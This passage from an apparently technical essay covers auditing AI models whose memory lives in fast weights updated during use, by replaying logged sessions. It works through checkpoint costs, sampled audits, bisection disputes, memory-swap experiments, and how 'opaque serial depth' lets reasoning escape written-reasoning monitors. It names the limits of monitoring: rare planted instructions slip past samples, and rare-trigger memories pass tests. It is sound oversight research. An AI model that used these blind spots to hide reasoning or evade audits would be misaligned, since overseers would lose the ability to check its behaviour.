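The overseer can replay 10,000 separate sessions on different GPUs, so having to run each session's updates in order hardly matters. But if all the month's tokens went into one shared memory, the replay would be a single chain of nearly a million updates. It would take about 2.4 hours even with a thousand GPUs, unless the operator had saved intermediate checkpoints.

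### How far apart to save checkpoints

For sessions that start from the same weights, the operator shouldn't save any checkpoints. A complete mid-session checkpoint, including attention caches, takes about 2.8 GB and costs 5 cents a month to store, while replaying the entire session costs less than a tenth of a cent.

A memory that lasts across sessions is different. Suppose the same model kept one memory all month, although its designers reset it for each document, and the operator saved it every $c$ tokens, between sessions, when there are no caches to save. Over $T$ tokens, that makes $T/c$ checkpoints. An audit asks for the memory at a random moment, which lies on average $c/2$ tokens after the latest checkpoint. The total cost of storage and replay is therefore

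$$K(c) = \frac{aST}{c} + \frac{nrc}{2}$$

where the symbols have these values in the example:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Storage price per byte for the month | 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹ dollars |
| $S$ | Size of the saved memory | 352 million bytes |
| $T$ | Tokens processed | 1 billion |
| $n$ | Audits | 100 |
| $r$ | Compute price per token | 6.55 × 10⁻⁹ dollars |

Closer checkpoints raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, $-aST/c^2 + nr/2$, equals zero, which gives

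$$c = \sqrt{\frac{2aST}{nr}}$$

With these numbers, $c$ is about 4.5 million tokens, or one checkpoint every 45 sessions. At this spacing the two terms are always equal, and here each comes to about a dollar and a half. An average audit takes 19 seconds. Without checkpoints, an average audit would replay half the month and take 72 minutes, and the hundred audits together would cost about 330 dollars.

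The checkpoints also split the chain of updates into 224 stretches that the overseer can replay in parallel. With each stretch on a separate GPU, replaying the whole month takes about 40 seconds and uses the same total compute as before. The month is verified if every stretch ends in the next saved state.

An operator doesn't need accurate prices to use the formula, because its square root reduces the effect of errors. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents rose 35% in 2026, which by itself would shorten the best spacing by 14%. Doubling the best spacing raises the total cost by a quarter. Model size should matter even less, since $S$ and $r$ both grow roughly in proportion to it, so their ratio stays the same. Keeping the checkpoints for a year instead of a month multiplies $a$ by 12 and makes the best spacing about three and a half times as long.

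Some audits need to replay a whole interval between checkpoints, not just rebuild the memory at one moment. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a check on training in which a verifier reruns one such interval, chosen at random. Each audit then costs $rc$ instead of $rc/2$, so the best checkpoint spacing falls to about 3.2 million tokens.

### Every session, a sample, or only after an alarm

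If we again treat the sessions as separate, an overseer could replay all 10,000 from the month, a random sample of 300, or only those that set off an alarm, say 20.

| Sessions replayed | GPU time | Cost | Cost if scaled to 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 2.4 hours | $6.54 | $600 |
| Random 300 | 4.3 minutes | $0.20 | $18 |
| 20 after an alarm | 17 seconds | $0.01 | $1.20 |

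At these prices, the compute for replay is hardly a reason to replay only a sample of sessions. Testing the rebuilt memories probably costs more. If the overseer tests each one with 100 questions and each answer is 500 tokens long, the model generates 50,000 tokens, which takes as much compute as prefilling 150,000 to 250,000. That is more than the session itself, and paying someone to read the answers may add to the cost.

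A sample works well against common faults. If a fraction $p$ of sessions has a fault, the chance that one random session is sound is $1-p$, so the chance of finding at least one faulty session among $m$ is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

| Sessions with the fault | Sample of 30 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26.0% | 95.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 25.9% | 95.0% |

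To have a 95% chance of catching at least one corrupted memory, the overseer needs to replay a random sample of about $3/p$ sessions, where $p$ is the fraction of sessions with corrupted memories. A server bug that corrupts one memory in a hundred will very likely turn up in a sample of 300. But if only one user's session contains planted instructions, a sample of 300 out of 10,000 has a 3% chance of including it. The formula treats the draws as independent, which slightly understates the chance of detection when the sample is a large part of the month's sessions.

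Sampling also saves less time than the sampled fraction suggests, because some of the work doesn't shrink with the sample. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) measures this for cryptographic proofs that a model ran correctly. For one very short prompt to TinyLlama, proving 5 random pieces out of 45 took 22% as long as proving all of them, but would have only an 11% chance of catching a fault in one fixed piece. The prover had to commit to every piece beforehand and always prove two others. Likewise, a replay operator has to log and hash every session, including the ones nobody will audit. The full proof took about 21 minutes, which is a good reason to prefer replay where the overseer can have the weights and the log.

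The check itself may also miss a fault. In *TAO*, a scheme for checking outsourced model runs, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) calculate the chance of detection by multiplying the share of runs checked by the chance that a check catches a fault. If 5% of runs are checked and a check misses one fault in a thousand, a provider who cheats has a 4.995% chance of being caught on each run. Ignoring false accusations, any penalty above about $20 would deter a provider who saves a dollar by cheating. This reasoning applies to an operator who secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but not to a memory that absorbed something harmful by accident, because then there is no one to deter.

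Replaying only after an alarm uses the least compute and concentrates it where there is already some reason for suspicion. But a false instruction stored in memory won't trigger an alarm if it hasn't yet affected the model's behavior, whereas a random audit might include that memory.

### What replay is too late to stop

Replaying a session may explain why an agent sent a payment or deleted a database, and may prevent the next mistake, but it can't undo what the agent did. Sampling adds further delay, since an overseer who draws the sample at the end of the month will see a faulty session about two weeks after it happened, on average.

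Yao and colleagues instead have the provider commit to a result, and payment becomes final only if nobody challenges the result within a set period. An operator could similarly hold an agent's riskier actions, such as bank transfers, until the overseer had replayed the session so far. Replaying a 128K-token session would take about a second for the small model and, if the work divided evenly across eight GPUs, about 13 seconds for a model with 70 billion weights. That delay is acceptable for a transfer, but probably not for every tool call.

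The overseer could shorten the wait by running a second copy of the memory alongside the session, one chunk behind the first, but this takes as much compute as replaying every session. An operator who only wants to test the memory before a risky action doesn't need replay and can copy the live memory instead. Replay adds independent evidence that the memory came from the log.

### Finding the first update that differs

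Suppose the overseer replays a 128-chunk session from the same log the operator used, but gets a different final memory from the one the operator committed to. If both sides have a hash of the memory state after every chunk, a referee can settle the dispute without replaying the whole session.

The two runs agree at the start and disagree at the end, so the referee uses bisection to find where they diverged. The referee first compares the hashes after chunk 64. If they differ, the runs had already diverged, so the referee checks chunk 32 next; if they match, the referee checks chunk 96. Each comparison halves the range, so seven are enough for 128 chunks. If the runs diverge at chunk 37, the referee checks chunks 64, 32, 48, 40, 36, 38 and 37, and finds that the memories matched after chunk 36 but not after chunk 37. Rerunning chunk 37 shows which run is wrong.

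Verde, a system by Arun and colleagues, applies the idea to training and inference. When there are fewer than 100 checkpoints, both sides skip the halving and send all their hashes at once, because hashes are small. A chat session could do the same with its 128 hashes.

Long training runs need more rounds. Hashing an 8-billion-weight model with its optimizer state takes about 15 seconds, too long to repeat after every step. Each side therefore saves $N$ checkpoints, finds the first one that differs, and reruns only the stretch before it with $N$ finer checkpoints. The extra computation is at most

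$$\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{N^2}+\frac{1}{N^3}+\dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

of the run, or 5.3% for $N = 20$ and 1.0% for $N = 100$. For an 8-billion-weight model, the checkpoints take a few hundred gigabytes in the first case and a few terabytes in the second. The shared memory with its million updates would need three rounds at $N = 100$, about 90 seconds of recomputation for each side, and 35 GB for the first set of checkpoints.

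Verde then searches inside the disputed step. Both sides list every operation in the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs. If the two sides used different operations, the model's specification shows which is right, and if their inputs differ, the earlier hashes do. The referee has to run the operation only when both sides list the same operation and inputs but different outputs, and running a single operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. A TTT update consists of the same kinds of operation, so the method should work on it too, though Arun and colleagues didn't test this.

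The main overhead comes before any dispute. Two parties must each run the whole computation, which at least doubles the work, and both need kernels that round identically. The slowdown from those kernels depends heavily on the hardware. The billion-weight Llama model that ran about 60% slower on an A100 took 218% longer for inference and 374% longer for training on the older, smaller T4. With 8 billion weights on a larger A100, inference took 98% longer and a light form of fine-tuning took 126% longer. These comparisons are with ordinary software at 32 bits, the only precision the kernels supported. A service that normally runs at 16 bits would probably slow down more. Gensyn already uses Verde in a product called Judge, which lets outsiders verify the model evaluations behind a prediction market.

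Bisection on hashes is useless without identical kernels. TAO instead compares the computed values, with a tolerance for each operation measured on four types of GPU. On models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations, bisection took 11 to 13 rounds to isolate one operation, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of a full forward pass. The team's attacks never got past the measured tolerances, but they succeeded up to 2.4% of the time on Qwen3-8B against looser limits derived from the theory of rounding.

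Those tests covered single runs of models with fixed weights. In a TTT session, a difference within tolerance at one chunk carries into the starting state of the next. The referee would have to restart each disputed chunk from one agreed memory state, and even then, many small errors in the same direction could pass.

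## What rebuilt weights tell an overseer: tests on T²Mem and related models

An overseer who has correctly rebuilt a model's memory can change that memory, give the model the same task again and see whether it acts differently. A transcript alone doesn't allow such experiments. The clearest published experiments of this kind were done on a robot.

### Three tests on a robot's memory

*T2Mem* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds fast weights to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The resulting model, T²Mem, changes about 9.5 million values as the robot watches and resets them before each attempt at a task. On 16 tasks that depend on something the robot can no longer see, the average success rate rose from 17.9% to 56.8%.

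In one of these tasks, the robot watches a video of coloured cubes until three containers cover them. It then has to lift the container hiding the cube of a given colour, though nothing in view shows which one that is.

The team first switched off all memory writes and kept everything else, including the learned starting weights. They ran 50 episodes of each task with three random seeds. The success rate fell by 82.67 percentage points on the container task, 64.67 on a task that requires counting repeated movements, and 41.33 on one that requires copying how a demonstrator moved a cube.

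The second test used 50 pairs of container episodes whose right answers conflict. For each episode, the scene, instruction and random seed stayed the same across conditions, while the memory was built from the episode's own video, the other episode's video or no video. Running every pair in both directions with three seeds gave 300 attempts per condition.

| Source of the memory | Successes |
|---|---|
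| The episode's own video | 300 of 300 |
| No video (starting weights) | 101 of 300 |
| The conflicting episode's video | 1 of 300 |

With an empty memory, the robot did about as well as guessing among three containers. With the wrong memory it almost always failed, so it must have been acting on what that memory contained.

The first test can't establish this, because switching off all writes may break the model. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, froze the fast weights of two released language models that use the layers of Sun and colleagues. On about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, perplexity rose from 12.8 to 54.2 in one model and from 11.3 to 50.6 in the other. A model this badly damaged will fail many tests for reasons unrelated to any particular memory, so an overseer learns more by swapping the memory's content than by emptying it.

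The third test showed that the useful writes came before the containers covered the cubes, at about frame 32 of the video. The robot succeeded 76.67% of the time with eight writes before that moment, as often as with all 16 writes, but only 20.67% of the time with eight writes after it.

These results are unusually clear, partly because the team trained a separate model for each task and the robot had only one thing to remember. In a long conversation, many passages could influence the same reply.

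### The same tests on a logged session

An overseer can run all three tests on any session the operator has logged. To skip one write, the overseer replays the log with the step size set to zero for that chunk. The tokens stay in the input, so attention can still read them. Omission replay, as in Abdullah X's deletion experiments, would instead remove the passage from the input.

Doing both helps separate the passage's influence through attention from its influence through the weights. If an assistant's strange advice disappears when the passage is removed but not when its write is skipped, the passage probably acted through attention. The separation isn't perfect, because a passage in TTT-E2E's attention window can still affect the next few updates.

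The overseer can also search for the chunk responsible for a behaviour. In a session of 128 chunks, the overseer replays the session once and branches off at each chunk, replaying the rest of the session without that chunk's write. This requires processing 8,256 chunks, the equivalent of 64.5 sessions. At the speed of the 760-million-weight TTT-E2E model, that takes about 71 seconds and costs around 5 cents, not counting the questions the overseer then asks the model with each of the 128 memories.

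This search fails if the session contains the same information twice. Suppose a user mentions a door code in chunk 20 and again in chunk 90. Skipping either write leaves the other in place, so the overseer might wrongly conclude that neither chunk matters. Replaying the session once for each pair of writes, with both skipped, would reveal the cause. The 8,128 replays would take a little under an hour on one GPU.

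An overseer could run the equivalent of the conflicting-video test by editing the log. The overseer would change "refunds need approval" to a sentence of the same token length with the opposite meaning, replay the session, and ask about refunds with the same random seed. If the answer reverses, the model relies on that sentence. As with omission replay, the overseer may also need to edit the model's later replies.

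T²Mem also tested how well a memory keeps old content. The test saved the keys and values from eight early frames, ran up to 300 later recorded frames through the memory, and then checked how closely the memory still returned each value when given its key. T²Mem's write rule, which weakens repetitive updates, had 18.8% to 46.9% less error than a version without that feature. An overseer could run the same check on any logged passage if the design uses keys and values. TTT-E2E does not use them.

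### Where the transcript and the memory differ

A model does not necessarily remember everything in its transcript. The TTT-E2E paper tests recall by hiding a pass-key in a long text and asking for it afterwards. The table gives the share of correct answers from models with 3 billion weights.

| Length of text | Full attention | TTT-E2E | Same attention window, no memory | Share of text in the window |
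|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 16K | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 32K | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 25% |
| 64K | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 12.5% |
| 128K | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 6.25% |

TTT-E2E's scores closely follow the last column. The model apparently found the key when it was still within the attention window and almost never otherwise, so the fast weights contributed nothing measurable to recall. They do improve the model's predictions of ordinary text. The designers attribute the poor recall to the memory compressing what it reads and dropping details that seem irrelevant, such as a random key.

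Other designs recall much more. The memory in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) reliably retrieved hidden facts from texts of 128K tokens, and it did better when the model read the text several times before answering. If a transcript showed the text only once, an overseer would not be able to tell from it how many times the model had read the text.

Corrections are another weak point. In T²Mem, success on the container task dropped from 88% to 29% when the containers changed places after covering the cubes. The team suspects that the underlying model is poor at reasoning about the swap, not that the memory lost the original positions. Hu removed the part of the update that depends on the memory's current prediction, which helps a new value replace an old one. With the updates adjusted to stay equally large, perplexity rose by only 2.8 to 2.9%. The test text wasn't designed to contain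 conflicting facts, so this is weak evidence about corrections. Still, if a user writes "Tuesday" and later corrects it to "Wednesday", an overseer shouldn't assume that the memory holds only the correction.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the information is missing, either. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, trained very small models to recall pairs of tokens scattered among noise. Some never learned the task and answered correctly only about 3% of the time. A linear decoder applied to their memory recovered about 52% of the pairs, compared with about 5% when it used the wrong keys. The models had stored much of the information but hadn't learned to use it. An overseer couldn't have discovered this from the transcript or by questioning the models, but could do the same decoding on a rebuilt memory.

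### Gradient ascent and what the weights store

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch with gradient ascent, which increases the memory's error at every write. Their language model, which used Zhang and colleagues' LaCT design, had slightly better perplexity with ascent (16.19) than with ordinary descent (16.43). Using the key in place of the query when reading the memory made almost no difference (16.18). Two image models gave similar results. If fast weights stored pairs of keys and values, gradient ascent ought to have ruined them. When the team let finished models take extra gradient steps at each write, the memory fitted its pairs better but the models performed worse.

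They conclude that the memory doesn't work by storing and looking up pairs. Their alternative starts from a memory whose last layer is a plain matrix, $f(x) = \phi(x)\,W$, where $\phi$ stands for all the earlier layers. After updates on tokens 0 to $t$, its output for a query $q$ is

$$o = \phi_{t+1}(q)\Big(W_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{t} \phi_i(k_i)^{\top} g_i\Big)$$

where $g_i$ is the step size times the direction in which the update pushes the output for key $k_i$. This has the form of linear attention, an older and simpler mechanism that adds up contributions from earlier tokens, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. In LaCT, switching to ascent only reverses the sign of $g_i$, and the rest of the model learns to reverse it back. Extra steps do harm because they produce a different mixture from the one the model trained with.

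In support of this account, the team reduced LaCT to plain linear attention step by step, and perplexity rose only from 16.43 to 16.80. The theory covers designs that train on keys and values and have a linear last layer, which excludes TTT-E2E.

Hu accepts the symmetry but not the conclusion. To illustrate the argument, suppose the one-weight memory starts at 0 and uses the loss $-vwk$ with a step size of 0.5. Storing the pair (1, 2) then gives $w = 1$ by descent and $w = -1$ by ascent. If a later layer in the ascent model multiplies by −1, the two models produce the same output, and the value is stored equally in both. Good performance under ascent therefore can't show that there is no memory. The sign does matter once training has fixed the rest of the model. When Hu reversed it in a trained model, perplexity rose from 12.8 to about 2,600, although that model used a different loss from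 LaCT's.

Hu's argument seems right to me as far as it goes, but the practical warning from Liu, Elflein and colleagues survives it.

An overseer can't assume that feeding a key into the rebuilt weights will return its paired value, because the rest of the model may have learned to read the memory in some other way.

Under the linear-attention account, an overseer can also use replay to find how much each logged token contributed to an answer, provided only the last layer changes during use. In that case $\phi$ is fixed, and each token adds a separate term to the answer. For example, if the one-weight memory with the loss $-vwk$ stores (1, 2) and then (1, 4) by descent, the weight ends at 3, with 1 from the first pair and 2 from the second. That split can't be recovered from the final weight alone, but replay computes each term along the way. The terms separate less cleanly in LaCT as published,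 because it also changes the earlier layers and rescales its weights.

### Attempts to decode a memory

No published work appears to decode the fast weights of TTT-E2E. The closest research is on Mamba, a family of language models that carry a fixed-size state from token to token and update it with a learned formula instead of a gradient step.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, built a tool that translates this state into words. They measured how small changes in the state affect the model's final activations, averaged over 1,000 text samples, and used this to find which words a given state favours. They tested whether the tool could find a concept that the model needed but had not written, such as a place it has to identify before answering a question about that place's neighbour. They scored the tool from 0 to 1, depending on how high it ranked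 the right word.

| Type of problem (Mamba-2) | Reading the state | Reading the ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | 0.795 | 0.460 |
| Correcting a typo | 0.706 | 0.303 |
| Association | 0.237 | 0.058 |

The state gave better results on all six types of problem, though the score for poetry was only 0.101. Edits to the state could also change which word the model reported, but they worked less well when the model had to reason from the edited concept. For example, if an edit replaced Brazil with Mexico in a question about language, the right answer would be "Spanish", but edited models often just named the new concept.

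*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) reports a similar result for small models trained to recall pairs. Their state shows no clear pattern until a projection maps it onto the vocabulary and reveals the stored pairs. Both results concern linear states, and a memory spread over several MLP layers may be much harder to decode.

Another approach is to have a model describe the change in its own weights. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained an add-on to do this, using weight changes whose content was already known. With it, fine-tuned models could report hidden behaviours and summarize what they had learned. This was a proof of concept on ordinary fine-tuning. To adapt it to TTT, researchers would need many memories with known contents, and they could make any number of these by running chosen texts through the model.

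### Hidden reasoning and opaque serial depth

Replay reproduces a hidden computation but does not make it visible. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may catch a harmful plan there, but not one that exists only in fast weights.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure of how much such reasoning a model could do. They treat the model's computation as a network of simple operations and mark the points that people can interpret, such as the tokens of its written reasoning. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that avoids the marked points, in the shallowest network of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Parallel operations don't add depth. Adding four numbers, for instance, has depth 2 because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the results.

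The calculated upper bound on depth for Google's Gemma 3 27B is 11,662, and it grows very slowly with the length of the text. If a network carries a hidden state from token to token, the depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text. If a model can read an uninterpretable memory, process what it finds and write the result back across many queries, neither the size of the model nor the length of the text limits the depth.

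Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, apply a version of this measure to TTT. They count gradient steps during use as part of the hidden path because the steps carry information forward in a form other than text. TTT-E2E concerns them more than simpler kinds of TTT because its training sends gradients back through the memory updates, which directly rewards the model for leaving hidden information that will be useful later. They still consider it considerably less dangerous than a model that feeds its hidden activations back into itself at every step, unless the memory updates are extremely frequent.

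A rough count for the 760-million-weight TTT-E2E model supports that ranking. During each chunk, hidden information can travel up through the 6 blocks with fast weights to the prediction and back down with the gradient. If the backward pass through a block is about as deep as the forward pass, this path is 12 blocks long. Over 128 chunks, that makes 1,536 blocks, or 64 times the 24 blocks of a single pass. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that a model that takes 1,000 reasoning steps in hidden activations reaches 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. Memory writes without any text, as in Jaber and Jaber's pondering model, could add depth.

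Replay can't reduce this depth, but it lets an overseer interrupt the hidden path at any chunk and observe the effect. The T²Mem team never translated their 9.5 million values into words, but they found which part of the video the robot depended on and showed that it acted on the content. That kind of evidence may be enough for an overseer who wants to know whether a particular web page caused a piece of advice.

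Experiments on rebuilt weights are much less useful for finding problems that nobody has noticed yet, because each experiment needs a behaviour to measure. A memory that changes the model's behaviour only in response to one rare phrase will pass any test that doesn't include the phrase. By contrast, a monitor reading a model's written reasoning may find a problem it wasn't looking for.

Better decoders might narrow the gap, and replay could help researchers test them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that part of a computation counts as interpretable if people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning. One existing test of this kind checks whether a classifier can detect that somebody altered the prompt. With replay, researchers could rebuild a memory with and without a given passage and check whether a decoder can tell the two versions apart. But Sheffield and colleagues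 doubt that tools for reading a model's internals will ever fully replace written reasoning, and they expect them to become less effective as models grow.

### Keeping the memory as text

The LessWrong sequence on continual learning argues for avoiding the problem by storing as much as possible in text. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a filter could then check an agent's memories as well as its inputs. This matters if an attacker feeds the agent harmful material in small pieces that each look innocent. A later post in the sequence describes the preferred design, in which an agent writes its memories in ordinary language through explicit tool calls, reasons about them in text when it uses them, and lets people edit or delete them.

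Text memory has its own safety drawback. If files contain everything an agent has learned, the agent can pass it all on by copying them, without stealing any weights.

The sequence also acknowledges that text may not be enough. The later post says some memories will probably be more efficient to store in weights, and it cites researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that open-ended learning is impossible without weight updates. It also discusses a method where one model improves another by rewriting its system prompt. The lessons stay readable, but a single prompt probably can't hold all of them, and the method doesn't perform as well as training the weights.

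T²Mem succeeded 56.8% of the time on 16 tasks from the robot benchmark. On the same tasks, systems that recorded progress as short written subgoals succeeded between 11.6% and 32.7% of the time when a language model wrote the subgoals, and 84.1% of the time when the simulator supplied correct subgoals with exact locations. Text could therefore carry most of what the robot needed, but the language models didn't write down the right information. The comparison is imperfect because the scores for the text systems come from the benchmark's creators, who trained their models differently.

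T²Mem beat the perfect subgoals on three tasks: stopping a cube, inserting a peg and following a route with a stick. On the peg task, it succeeded 36.0% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the perfect subgoals. These tasks seem to depend on timing and movement as well as facts, and timing and movement may be hard to describe in a sentence.
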